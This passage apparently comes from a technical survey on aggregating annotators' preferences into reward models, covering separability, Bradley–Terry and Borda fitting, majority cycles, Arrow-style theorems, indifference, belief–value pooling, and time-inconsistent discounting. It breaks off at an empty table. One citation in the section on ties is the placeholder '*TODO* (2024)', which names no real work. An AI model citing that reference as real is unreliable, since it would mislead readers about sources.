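| | Long technical | Short technical | Long casual | Short casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Annotator 1 always prefers long answers, by three points on technical topics and one point on casual ones. Annotator 2 always prefers short answers, by one point on technical topics and three on casual ones. Each also has a preference between technical and casual answers that doesn't change with length. But their average scores favour long answers on technical topics and short answers on casual ones, so the preferred length depends on the topic.

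The reversal can happen only if people disagree about which length is better, since otherwise the average would have the same preference by unanimity. The strength of at least one person's preference must also vary with the topic, since otherwise the average gap would be the same for both topics.

The result may be a sensible compromise, because each annotator gets their way where length matters more to them. However, a developer who examined the pooled scores might conclude that people want the length of an answer to suit its topic, which neither annotator wants.

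### Groups with several criteria

Decision analysts study the same problem in committees that choose, for example, where to build a facility. In *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, Baucells and Sarin (2002) assume that people can compare their utilities, following Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives. They also assume that if two separate subgroups both prefer the same option, so does the combined group. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

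Let λᵢ be person i's weight in the group, βᵢₐ the importance that person i gives to criterion a, and vᵢₐ that person's rating of an option on the criterion, from 0 to 1. If everyone's utility is additive, so is the group's. The group's importance weight for criterion a is the average of the individual ones,

βₐ = Σ λᵢβᵢₐ / Σ λᵢ,

and its rating of an option on that criterion is

vₐ = Σ λᵢβᵢₐvᵢₐ / Σ λᵢβᵢₐ.

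People who consider a criterion important therefore have more influence on how the group rates options on it. When reward models are pooled, an annotator who cares a lot about style would have more influence on which style the pooled model prefers.

Baucells and Sarin derive the weights λᵢ, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open, from compromises between pairs of people. Suppose two people agree on how to rate options on each of three criteria, but one gives the criteria importance weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, and the other 30%, 40% and 30%. If they settle on 22% for the first criterion, the first person must have 40% of the weight in the pair and the second 60%. The other two importance weights are then 36% and 42%. For n people, n − 1 such agreements are enough, provided they link everyone. The example shows that a compromise on one feature determines the compromise on all the others, though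 thousands of annotators could hardly negotiate this way.

Additive scores cannot represent features that reinforce each other. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) reports a more flexible condition from Keeney and Raiffa's book. A set of features is utility independent of the rest if a person's preferences among lotteries over those features do not depend on the fixed values of the others. If this holds for every set of features, the person's utility is either a sum or a product of one term per feature, apart from a constant. When a feature has two versions and the person always prefers one to the other, utility independence is the same as ordinal separability. The table of long and short answers therefore shows that averaging can destroy utility independence too.

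The product form can also be lost in averaging. Baucells and Sarin show that with two criteria it survives if everyone rates options on each criterion in the same way, and is generally lost otherwise. The average contains products of each person's own two ratings, whereas a product of group ratings also multiplies one person's rating on the first criterion by another's on the second.

They describe the extension to more criteria as straightforward, but with three criteria the product form can be lost even if everyone's ratings agree. Suppose two people's utilities start at 1, and each criterion an option meets doubles the first person's utility and quadruples the second's. Their average utility is 1, 3, 10 or 36 when the option meets none, one, two or three criteria. The product form requires the successive increases to grow by a constant factor, but the increases here are 2, 7 and 26, which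 grow by factors of 3.5 and about 3.7.

### Fitting one model to everyone's comparisons

A single reward model fitted to pooled comparisons can lose separability even when every annotator's scores are additive. In the next example, annotator 1 always scores a long answer two points above an equally correct short one, and annotator 2 does the opposite. Among answers of the same length, both prefer correct to partly correct and partly correct to wrong.

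| | Long correct | Short correct | Long partly correct | Short partly correct | Long wrong | Short wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1's score | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Annotator 2's score | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean score | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total Borda points | 8 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry score | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.5 |

The mean scores are additive and don't depend on length. For the last row, each annotator always picks the response they score higher, and training compares every pair equally often. The fitted scores then follow the Borda points, as the Borda theorem implies. The reward model scores short answers about 0.7 points higher than long ones when both are correct, and about 0.7 points lower when both are wrong.

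The Borda rule measures the gap between two responses by how many others a person ranks between them. Annotator 1 ranks the short partly correct answer between the two wrong answers and nothing between the two correct ones. Annotator 2 ranks it between the two correct answers and nothing between the two wrong ones. The Borda rule therefore gives length more weight for annotator 2 among correct answers and for annotator 1 among wrong ones, even though length changes each annotator's own score by two points in both cases.

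The reversal persists even when annotators are not perfectly consistent. If they choose at random according to the Bradley–Terry model with the scores in the table, it shrinks to about 0.2 points.

A reward model limited to the sum of a length term and a correctness term would show no length preference when fitted to these data. Large networks are not limited in this way. The example also needs more than four responses. If two features have two versions each and all comparisons are equally frequent, every separable ranking gives the four responses Borda points of 3, 2, 1 and 0. These points are additive across the features, so their total across individuals is additive too.

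### Majority voting on each pair

If everyone's preferences are ordinally separable, majority preferences are too. Suppose people vote on whether a long or a short answer is better when the two are alike in all other features. Someone with ordinally separable preferences votes the same way whatever those shared features are, so the tally is the same whether both answers are correct or both are wrong. In *The Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner in the Logrolling Setting*, Gehrlein, Le Breton and Lepelley (2017) credit this observation to Hollard and Le Breton.

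The price is that majority preferences may form a Condorcet cycle. Three annotators could have these rankings, all of them separable:

- Short ornate, long ornate, short plain, long plain
- Long plain, long ornate, short plain, short ornate
- Short plain, short ornate, long plain, long ornate

A majority prefers short answers to long ones, and a majority prefers plain answers to ornate ones. Yet the first two annotators prefer a long ornate answer to a short plain one. A short plain answer therefore beats a long plain one, which beats a long ornate one, which beats the short plain one. Political scientists call this pattern logrolling, or vote trading, because each of the first two annotators accepts their less preferred option on the feature that matters less to them.

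If one response beats all the others, it must have the majority's preferred version of every feature. But separability makes such a winner only slightly more likely. Gehrlein and colleagues calculate the probability of a winner for two features with two versions each and a very large number of voters. If every separable ranking is equally likely for each voter, there is a winner 83.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% if all rankings are equally likely. In a second model, where every division of the voters among the possible rankings is equally likely, the figures are 87.5% with separability and 83.8% without. Real annotators have more in common than these random voters, so cycles among them may be rarer.

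Voters with separable preferences can produce any pattern of majority preferences that is itself separable. *Logrolling and a McGarvey theorem for separable tournaments* (Le Breton and Hollard, 1996) proved this for features with two versions. *An extension of a theorem on the aggregation of separable preferences* (Vidu, 1999) extended the result to features with any number of versions, and to the size of each majority as well as its direction.

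This freedom causes trouble when a reward model has to turn majority preferences into scores. Training on majority labels ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many others each response beats. Suppose the majority prefers long answers to short ones on each of three topics: food, history and art. When both length and topic differ, the majority preferences are as follows:

- The short answer about food beats the long answers about history and art.
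- The long answer about food loses to the short answers about history and art.
- The long answer about history beats the short one about art, and the long answer about art beats the short one about history.

For each topic, comparisons between answers of the same length add as many wins to the long answer as to the short one, so they cannot change which of the two ranks higher. In the remaining comparisons, the short answer about food wins two and the long one wins one. The Copeland rule therefore prefers short answers about food, but it prefers long answers about history and art by two wins to one. By Vidu's theorem, 19 annotators with separable rankings can produce this pattern. A reward model trained on majority labels can therefore lose ordinal separability even though the labels keep it.

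### Which properties of rankings survive in general

Endriss and Grandi study networks of arrows, which can represent people's preferences, and give a general account of which properties survive pooling. They call a pooling rule neutral if, whenever two arrows have the same supporters, the rule accepts both or rejects both.

Every neutral rule preserves ordinal separability. The arrow from "long correct" to "short correct" has the same supporters as the arrow from "long wrong" to "short wrong", so a neutral rule accepts both or neither. Endriss and Grandi use this reasoning to show that neutral rules preserve symmetry, the property that every arrow's reverse is also present.

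Other properties are much harder to preserve. Their main theorem concerns properties with three characteristics:

- Contagious: under certain conditions, accepting one arrow forces the acceptance of a neighbouring arrow.
- Implicative: under certain conditions, accepting two particular arrows forces the acceptance of a third.
- Disjunctive: under certain conditions, at least one of two particular arrows must be accepted.

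Transitivity is contagious and implicative, and completeness is disjunctive, because it requires an arrow in at least one direction between any two responses.

The theorem applies to rules for at least three responses that accept every arrow everyone draws, reject every arrow nobody draws, and decide on each arrow based only on who drew it. Endriss and Grandi prove that any such rule that always preserves a property with all three characteristics is a dictatorship, meaning that it copies one person's arrows between different responses. Arrow's theorem is a special case.

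The proof uses winning groups, the sets of people whose support leads the rule to accept an arrow. Contagiousness ensures that the same groups win for every arrow. Because the property is implicative, the overlap of any two winning groups is also a winning group. Because it is disjunctive, for any group, either that group or everyone outside it must win.

Any winning group with at least two members can be divided into two parts, one of which must win. If the first part does not win, everyone outside it forms a winning group. The overlap between that group and the original is the second part, which must therefore win. Repeatedly dividing the winning part eventually leaves a winning group of one person, the dictator.

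Majority voting avoids dictatorship because it does not guarantee transitivity. It still preserves completeness when the number of people is odd and no one's ranking contains ties.

Restricting people to separable rankings does not avoid Arrow's theorem. With two features that have two versions each, only eight of the 24 possible rankings of the four responses are separable, but those eight include all six orders of any three responses. Each set of three therefore has a dictator by Arrow's theorem, and the dictator must be the same person for every set because any two sets share a pair of responses.

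If the pooled ranking can leave some pairs of responses uncompared, Endriss and Grandi's second theorem allows oligarchies, which accept an arrow exactly when every member of a fixed group draws it. An oligarchy of all annotators treats them equally and preserves both transitivity and separability. But it leaves two responses uncompared whenever one annotator disagrees with the rest, and a reward model has to score both.

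### Independent features in the policy

Additive rewards have a simple effect on a policy. Suppose features are independent under the reference policy, so that it is a product of one probability per feature, p₁(y₁) · … · pₘ(yₘ). The optimal policy for an additive reward is then

π*(y) ∝ [p₁(y₁) · exp(β r₁(y₁))] · … · [pₘ(yₘ) · exp(β rₘ(yₘ))].

Each factor contains one feature, so the features remain independent.

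In a real language model, they are rarely independent to begin with. Long answers may tend to be more ornate, for example. The more general fact is that an additive reward does not change the odds ratio between two features,

π(long ornate) · π(short plain) / [π(long plain) · π(short ornate)],

because the terms for length and style cancel. A reward that is not additive usually does change it. Optimising the mean scores in the first table with β = 1 multiplies the odds ratio between length and topic by e², or about 7.4.

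Averaging additive scores therefore keeps features independent in the ideal policy, but averaging policies may not. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probabilities to the four combinations of length and style. Annotator 1 adds two points for a long answer and two for an ornate one, while annotator 2 adds two points for a short answer and two for a plain one. With β = 1, the ideal policy for annotator 1 makes 88% of answers long and, independently, 88% ornate. The ideal policy for annotator 2 makes 12% of answers long and 12% ornate.

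| | Long ornate | Long plain | Short ornate | Short plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the mean score | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Mean of the two policies | 39.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 39.5% |

In the second row, length and style are strongly correlated, for the same reason that the linear pool made two events correlated in the second section.

Annotators with additive utilities have no reason to object to the correlation itself. Bacchus and Grove define features as additively independent if a person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each feature the same probabilities, however the features are correlated. This holds exactly when the person's utility is additive. In their example of a person who isn't indifferent, being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. If all four outcomes are equally likely,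 the expected utility is 2. An even chance of both or neither raises it to 2.5, although health and wealth each still have a probability of 50%.

Both policies in the table give each annotator an expected score of 2, so if the scores are utilities, both annotators are indifferent between the policies. But the averaged policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy is about 0.18 instead of zero. In general, if the features are independent under the reference policy, correlating them increases the divergence without improving the expected value of any additive reward.

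*CP-nets* (2011) describes additive independence as a very strong requirement and considers a conditional version more promising in practice. Bacchus and Grove call two sets of features X and Y conditionally additively independent given the remaining features Z if X and Y are additively independent whenever Z is fixed. The utility then has the form

f(X, Z) + g(Z, Y).

Under conditional additive independence, the value of brevity can depend on the topic but not on the style. For example, brevity might add one point to an answer about food and two to an answer about history, while a plain style adds half a point and one point respectively. A weighted average of such scores has the same form, so the property survives averaging. If length and style are also independent given the topic under the reference policy, they are still independent given the topic under the optimal policy. This conditional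 independence is the counterpart of the Markov independence that the logarithmic pool preserves.

Bacchus and Grove prove that a network of undirected links can represent all of a person's conditional additive independences. In this network, two sets of features are independent given a third exactly when every path between them passes through the third. If people have different networks, the average score needs only links that appear in at least one of them.

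Even so, conditional additive independence does not guarantee ordinal separability. The average score may rank short answers higher on one topic and long answers higher on another, even when no individual does.

### Values that are not separable to begin with

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) question whether people's values are separable in the first place. They consider what a single person wants from a rule that decides many cases, such as who receives each kidney or, in principle, how a language model answers each prompt. They study separability across these cases rather than across the features of one response.

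In their model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight and a utility function over whole rules. Take a case x with two possible decisions, y and y′, and let F be the rule's behaviour in all other cases. A priority is perfectly separable if the gain from choosing y instead of y′ at x is the same for every F. This is additive separability with each case treated as one feature of the rule.

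Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model and similar score-based models correspond exactly to the special case where all priorities are perfectly separable and people are never undecided.

Many ordinary values are not separable across features. Suppose a rule assigns two equally useful goods to Ann and Ben, and an egalitarian wants each of them to receive one. The egalitarian then wants the first good to go to whoever does not get the second. An annotator with this view who must say who should get the first good, without knowing who gets the second, has no reason to favor either person.

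Flanigan and Si show that such a priority has no effect on the comparisons, even with unlimited data. If someone gives equality a weight of 90% and helping relatives 10%, and only Ann is a relative, their answers will reflect only the second. The rule that scores highest under the learned model gives Ann both goods. If each priority's utility runs from 0 to 1, this rule has a total utility of 0.10 by the person's own values, compared with 0.95 for splitting the goods.

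A preference for proportionality can instead produce misleading answers. Suppose someone wants 55% of the benefits to go to one group and 45% to another. When asked about each good, they worry slightly more that the first group will get nothing than that the second will, so they favour the first group every time. A score-based model can fit these answers perfectly, but the rule it scores highest gives everything to the first group.

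These examples are very small, and the theorem assumes that people give equal weight to every way the rule might behave in other cases. Real annotators may expect some behaviours more than others. Someone who thinks a system usually favours Ben may choose Ann. That choice is some evidence about their view of equality, but it also depends on their belief about the system.

The objection implies that an annotator's reward model may be separable because of the form of the questions rather than the annotator's values. Averaging such models preserves separability, but it cannot restore a concern for equality that none of them contains.

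Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities directly and using those priorities to interpret their comparisons. This could help a developer learn that people want proportionality, but a reward that scores one answer at a time could not enforce it. The developer would have to reward many answers together, much as Gao and colleagues did in their survey experiment.

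## Does conditional indifference survive?

Some annotators stop caring about style once an answer is wrong, so they give its plain and ornate versions the same score. If every annotator does this, the two versions also have the same average score. But pooling can misrepresent indifference when annotators stop caring under different conditions, when their preferences cancel out, or when the developer pools their beliefs separately from their values.

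### When everyone shares the condition

Suppose three annotators score a wrong answer 1, 0 and −2, whatever its style. Two wrong answers that differ only in style then have the same list of scores, so any rule that uses only this list gives them the same pooled score. The median is 0 for both, and the minimum is −2. This holds even if the annotators don't score on a common scale. Pooling choice probabilities also preserves the indifference, because the linear and logarithmic pools of several 50% chances are both 50%.

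Economists use the name Pareto indifference for the requirement that a group be indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) shows that, roughly speaking, this requirement holds if and only if the group's ranking comes from a linear combination of the individual scores. The result assumes that the group's ranking has the same kind of structure as the individual ones, such as ranking lotteries by expected utility. The minimum and the median don't fit this assumption, and they can violate Pareto indifference when the options include lotteries. Suppose two annotators score response A at 2 and 0, B at 0 and 2, and C at 1 each. Both are indifferent between C and a coin toss between A and B. But if the reward is the minimum score, C earns 1 and the coin toss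 earns 0 whichever response it picks.

Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons can also create a preference that nobody has. In the earlier example of two annotators whose mixed choices violated the Bradley–Terry model, one chose A over B, and B over C, with odds of 9:1 each, while the other was indifferent among all three. If C is a wrong answer with a plain and an ornate version, neither annotator may care which version they see. But if the developer compares the plain version only with B and the ornate version only with A, the fitted model scores the ornate version about 0.63 points higher. This is because adding the A–B and B–C score gaps puts C further below A than comparing the two directly does. By the Borda theorem, comparing both versions equally often with the same responses prevents the problem.

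Majority labels are flawed in a different way, because they can record a preference that no annotator has. When three annotators are indifferent between two versions of a wrong answer but must choose one, their votes always produce a majority. If they choose at random, these labels should favor each side about equally over many prompts.

### When the conditions differ

Suppose annotator 1 cares about style only if an answer is correct, and annotator 2 only if it is safe. Each gives 0 to any answer that fails their own condition, and otherwise gives 1 to an ornate answer and 3 to a plain one. In the table, the ornate version's score comes first.

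| | Correct and safe | Correct but unsafe | Wrong but safe | Wrong and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Mean | 1, 3 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |
| Minimum | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The mean is indifferent to style only when an answer is both wrong and unsafe. This indifference becomes rare with more annotators. If ten annotators each have an unrelated condition that fails for half of all answers, the mean is indifferent to style for about one answer in a thousand.

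For annotator 2, safety is a strict gate, because no improvement in style can make up for a lack of it. The mean turns this gate into a trade-off, giving 1.5 to a correct, unsafe, plain answer and only 1 to a correct, safe, ornate one. If the reference policy produces these two answers equally often, the ideal policy with β = 2 produces the unsafe one 2.7 times as often as the safe one. This may be a fair compromise, since annotator 1 prefers the unsafe answer by two points and annotator 2 prefers the safe one by only one. But in the pooled scores, good style counts half as much as usual when an answer is unsafe, which is true of neither annotator.

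The minimum keeps both gates, but it ignores style whenever either condition fails, even though one annotator may still care about style. It also depends on the zero point of each person's scores, which comparisons cannot determine. If annotator 2's scores were all five points higher, the minimum would always be annotator 1's score, and safety would no longer matter. A developer who wants safety to be a strict gate can reject unsafe answers before averaging scores, but must then decide whose conditions to treat this way.

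### When opposed preferences cancel

When two annotators have opposite preferences of equal strength, their average scores tie, although neither annotator is indifferent. Win rates can hide this disagreement too. If 50% of labels favour plain answers, perhaps nobody cares about style, or perhaps half the annotators strongly prefer each version. Any style will do if nobody cares, but a developer might let users choose if annotators are split.

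Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that other win rates are ambiguous too. A 70% win rate could come from any of these populations:

- 70% of people always choose the first response and 30% always choose the second.
- Everyone chooses the first response 70% of the time, at random.
- 40% of people prefer the first response, and the other 60% have no preference and toss a coin because they have to choose.

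Asking people the same question twice helps show how much of their disagreement is persistent. In the first population, two different people disagree 42% of the time, but nobody disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the second, people disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers 42% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates measures how much of the disagreement is persistent. Repeated questions alone can't distinguish random choice from a lack of preference, but an option to abstain can. Together, the two methods determine all the quantities in their model.

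The method was tested only on synthetic data generated from the model. It also assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their tastes are fixed. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more firmly divided than they are.

### What one more answer or option can recover

A developer can also learn about hidden disagreement by asking people to choose among three responses instead of two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people's scores are the exact opposite of the other half's. Every pairwise comparison then has a 50% win rate, however strong the preferences are, but three-way choices can reveal the split. Suppose half the population scores a long answer at 3, a medium one at 0 and a short one at −3,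 and the other half does the reverse. Only about 5% would choose the medium answer from all three, whereas a third would if everyone were indifferent.

Using an earlier result from econometrics, Chidambaram and colleagues show that one choice per annotator among three responses is enough to determine the whole distribution of tastes. This requires that scores be linear in known features, that the responses vary enough, and that what annotators are shown doesn't depend on their tastes. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a similar result when people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution. With choices among three responses, one can tell whether people who like one response also tend to like another, which is impossible with pairwise data.

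These results assume unlimited data, and the practical gain so far is modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with each person making one choice. They sorted the people into types and trained a policy for each type. When people chose between two options, the best policies for the two opposed types predicted those types' preferences 52% and 55% of the time. With three options, the figure was 58% for both. Policies trained with the true types known reached 76% and 77%.

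Two pairwise comparisons per person can also be enough. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people's scores are linear in the features, that everyone chooses the response they score higher, and that everyone's feature weights have the same overall size. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person identifies the average weights, and therefore the response with the highest average score, but not how much people differ.

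For example, one population might be evenly split over style and indifferent to length, while another is evenly split over length and indifferent to style. Every comparison divides both populations evenly. But each person could be asked to choose between a long plain answer and a short ornate one, and then between a short plain answer and a long ornate one. People who care about style would choose the same style twice, while people who care about length would choose each style once. Pairs of choices from the same person therefore reveal which feature nobody in the population cares about.

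Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person determine the whole distribution of weights in their model. A single question per person about whether they strongly prefer one response is also enough, for almost any definition of "strongly". To use pairs of answers, the developer needs a record of which answers came from the same person, which many datasets lack. The developer must also be able to produce comparisons that isolate any combination of features. Because everyone's weights have the same overall size, the model can represent what people care about most, but not how much they care overall or whether they are indifferent to everything.

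### Reporting ties and indecision

Annotators could say that they are indifferent, but *TODO* (2024) points out that the standard loss for direct preference optimisation cannot handle tied labels. It needs a winner and a loser in every comparison. A developer could count each tie as half a win for each response, but then a population in which everyone reports a tie would look the same as one that is evenly split.

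A single person can also be torn between two options without being indifferent. Flanigan and Si model this by adding up a person's reasons for each option separately. If the person has little reason to favour either, they are indifferent, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If the reasons for both are strong and nearly equal, the person is in conflict, as when choosing between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two totals, so it gives each option a probability near 50% in both cases.

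Such indecision seems common. Flanigan and Si examined interviews with 20 people who had each talked through three decisions about who should receive a kidney. They found that 18 of the people showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort.

Flanigan and Si then simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose. Each simulated person gave different weights to five features of possible recipients, and a Bradley–Terry learner estimated the weights. The table shows the learned rule's loss, measured by the person's own values, as a share of the available range.

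| How the person settles indecision | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the recipient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because the learned weights usually still point in roughly the right direction, but the rule can be badly wrong in particular cases.

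Letting people report indecision also made learning faster. Flanigan and Si measured the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 if the learner used the reports and 0.34 if it discarded the questions on which people were undecided. If people had to choose and did so exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the error was 0.16. A report of indecision is informative because it places the person close to the boundary between two choices, whereas a choice shows only which side they are on.

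The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, and the learner chose which questions to ask. Real annotators might report indecision to avoid thinking, and the option to report it would probably be less useful if questions were chosen at random. When indecision was extremely common, idealised forced choices worked better.

Asking people to distinguish indifference from conflict hardly affected the speed of learning, but the distinction may still matter for pooling. If one annotator is indifferent between two responses, a developer can follow another annotator's preference without making the first worse off, whereas an annotator in conflict loses something important whichever response the developer chooses.

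### When beliefs and values are pooled separately

A person's score for an answer can depend both on how likely they think it is to be right and on how much they would value a right answer. Suppose two annotators compare a safe answer, which both value at 8, with a risky answer that is worth nothing if it is wrong.

| | Chance that the risky answer is right | Value if right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
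| Annotator 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.2 | 40 | 8 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 25 | 8 |

Both annotators are indifferent between the two answers, and averaging their expected values preserves this indifference. But if the developer averages their beliefs and values separately and then multiplies the two averages, the risky answer is worth 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, so it beats the safe one. The result is too high because the more confident annotator places less value on a right answer.

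Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that this conflict is general. As Peitler and Schlag summarise the result, a group whose members differ in both beliefs and values cannot satisfy the Pareto condition and also rank options by expected utility with a single set of beliefs and values.

Harsanyi's theorem helps to explain why. If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its expected utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Consider a bet that gives outcome x if the risky answer is right and outcome z if it is wrong, and let u₁ and u₂ be the annotators' utilities. With equal weights, the sum is

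0.8u₁(x) + 0.2u₂(x) + 0.2u₁(z) + 0.8u₂(z).

Annotator 1's values count four times as much as annotator 2's if the answer is right, but only a quarter as much if it is wrong. A group with a single set of values would have to use the same mixture of their values in both cases. That is impossible unless the annotators have the same beliefs, one's utilities are a rescaled version of the other's, or one annotator has no influence.

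The conflict disappears if people differ only in their values or only in their beliefs, since the group can then average whichever differs. McCarthy and colleagues extend the result in both cases to infinite populations and to people who cannot compare every pair of options.

In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed weakening the Pareto condition. They argued that unanimity should count for little when people agree for incompatible reasons, as when two people agree to a duel because each expects to win. Suppose each is 90% sure of winning, and values a win at 1 and a loss at −5. Each then expects to gain 0.4, but with a 50% chance of winning, each would expect to lose 2. Their weaker condition therefore requires the group to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Under this condition, the group's values and beliefs are each a weighted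 average of those of its members.

This supports the 12.5 in the example. If both annotators learned that the risky answer had a 50% chance of being right, it would be worth 5 to annotator 1 and 20 to annotator 2. One would prefer the safe answer and the other the risky one, so their indifference depended on beliefs that cannot both be accurate. Peitler and Schlag note that other economists keep the Pareto condition and weaken expected utility instead. Averaging the annotators' finished scores follows this approach, and it may be reasonable when the developer knows no more about the facts than the annotators do.

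When the developer can check the facts, it seems better to ask annotators how much they would value a right answer and to estimate separately how likely the answer is to be right. Ordinary comparisons don't separate the two. In a Bradley–Terry model, both annotators would choose the risky answer half the time, so their labels wouldn't show that they disagree about both its accuracy and its value.

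## Can people with different time preferences share one consistent reward?

So far, every response has received a single score. An AI agent working through a long task can instead receive a reward at each step, and people may differ in how much they care about later steps. If they do, pooling their preferences with fixed weights can make the agent abandon its plans, even though each person would keep to theirs.

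The standard model describes such a task as a series of states. In each state s, the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to another state. The reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there or how long it took. The value of a plan is the discounted sum of its rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is the discount factor, usually between 0 and 1. A person with a constant discount factor is consistent over time. Each step of delay always multiplies a reward's value by γ, so if a plan is best today, the rest of it will still be best tomorrow.

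### Why an average grows more patient

Suppose two people value the same rewards but have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and a developer gives their discounted sums equal weight.

| Steps from now | Weight of a reward, first person | Second person | Average | Average's discount for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
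| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.90 |

The second person gives almost no weight to distant rewards, so the first person's patience determines how the average compares them.

If both people are offered a choice between 10 points at one step and 12 points at the next, the first always prefers to wait and the second always prefers the 10 points. Under the average, waiting is better if the choice is at least three steps away, but taking the 10 points is better if they are available now. An agent that follows the average will therefore plan to wait, then take the 10 points once they are available.

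*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how much value this can lose. At each step, an agent chooses between work, which earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play, which earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, more than working from the start (3.00) or playing twice first (3.18), so the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

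### The impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids the problem. The theorem has four axioms:

- Expected utility: each person, and the pool, ranks lotteries over possible futures by expected utility.
- Dynamic consistency: if two plans start with the same action, the preference between them is the same before and after that action.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two futures, so is the pool.
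- Technical conditions: the rule works for every combination of individual preferences, and each person's preferences can affect the result.

The first two axioms imply that the value of taking action a in state s and then following a plan Π is

V(s, a, Π) = r(s, a) + γ(s, a) · V(next state, Π).

The discount factor may vary with the state and action here, and a constant factor is a special case.

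Under expected utility and Pareto indifference, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the pooled value is a weighted sum of the individual values. Pitis applies the theorem to all futures at once, including lotteries between futures that start in different states, so the weights are context-free, meaning the same ones apply in every state and to every plan.

To see the contradiction, take two plans that start with the same action and then diverge. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in value between their continuations for two people with weights w₁ and w₂. Before the action, the pooled difference is

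w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

if one discounts each person's difference and then pools. If one pools first and then applies the pool's own discount factor γ, it is

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

The axioms require the two to be equal for every pair of continuations. If only the first person is indifferent between the continuations, D₁ is zero and γ must equal γ₂. If only the second person is indifferent, γ must equal γ₁. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, γ would have to equal both values, which is impossible.

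The contradiction disappears if everyone has the same discount factor, since the pooled reward can then be a weighted sum of the individual rewards. Pitis asks whether one time preference might be objectively correct, which would justify using one factor for everyone, but leaves the question open.

### Weights that record the past

Pitis's repair lets the weights depend on what has already happened. After each action, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor:

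new wᵢ = old wᵢ · γᵢ(s, a).

In the work-and-play example, the weights after one step are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent works as planned.

The pooled reward is no longer Markovian, because the same action in the same state can earn different rewards at different times. Adding the current weights to the state makes it Markovian again. This takes one number per person, whereas adding the whole history would make the number of possible states grow exponentially with the length of the history. If the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on how many steps have passed, so adding a step counter is enough for any number of people.

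In practice, the developer has to know each person's discount factor, which comparisons of single responses don't reveal. The theorem also leaves the pool's discount factor undetermined. Changing it rescales everyone's weights together. This cannot affect a choice between continuations of the same history, but it does affect comparisons between different histories. Pitis calls this a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

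The repair also shifts influence towards patient people. If two people with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 start with equal weights, the patient one has 99.7% of the weight after ten steps. The update has the same form as Raiffa's rule for the linear pool, but under that rule people lose influence because they predicted events badly. Here, the impatient person loses influence only because they cared less about later steps at the start, even though they may care a great deal about those steps when they arrive.

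For this reason Pitis does not recommend following the first plan forever, and proposes "historical discounting" as a compromise. At each step, the new weights are a mixture of the updated weights, with share η, and the weights the agent would have if it were starting afresh. Pitis tests this on an agent whose preferences shift over ten steps towards valuing occasional play:

| η | What the agent does | Value by the first step's preferences |
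|---|---|---|
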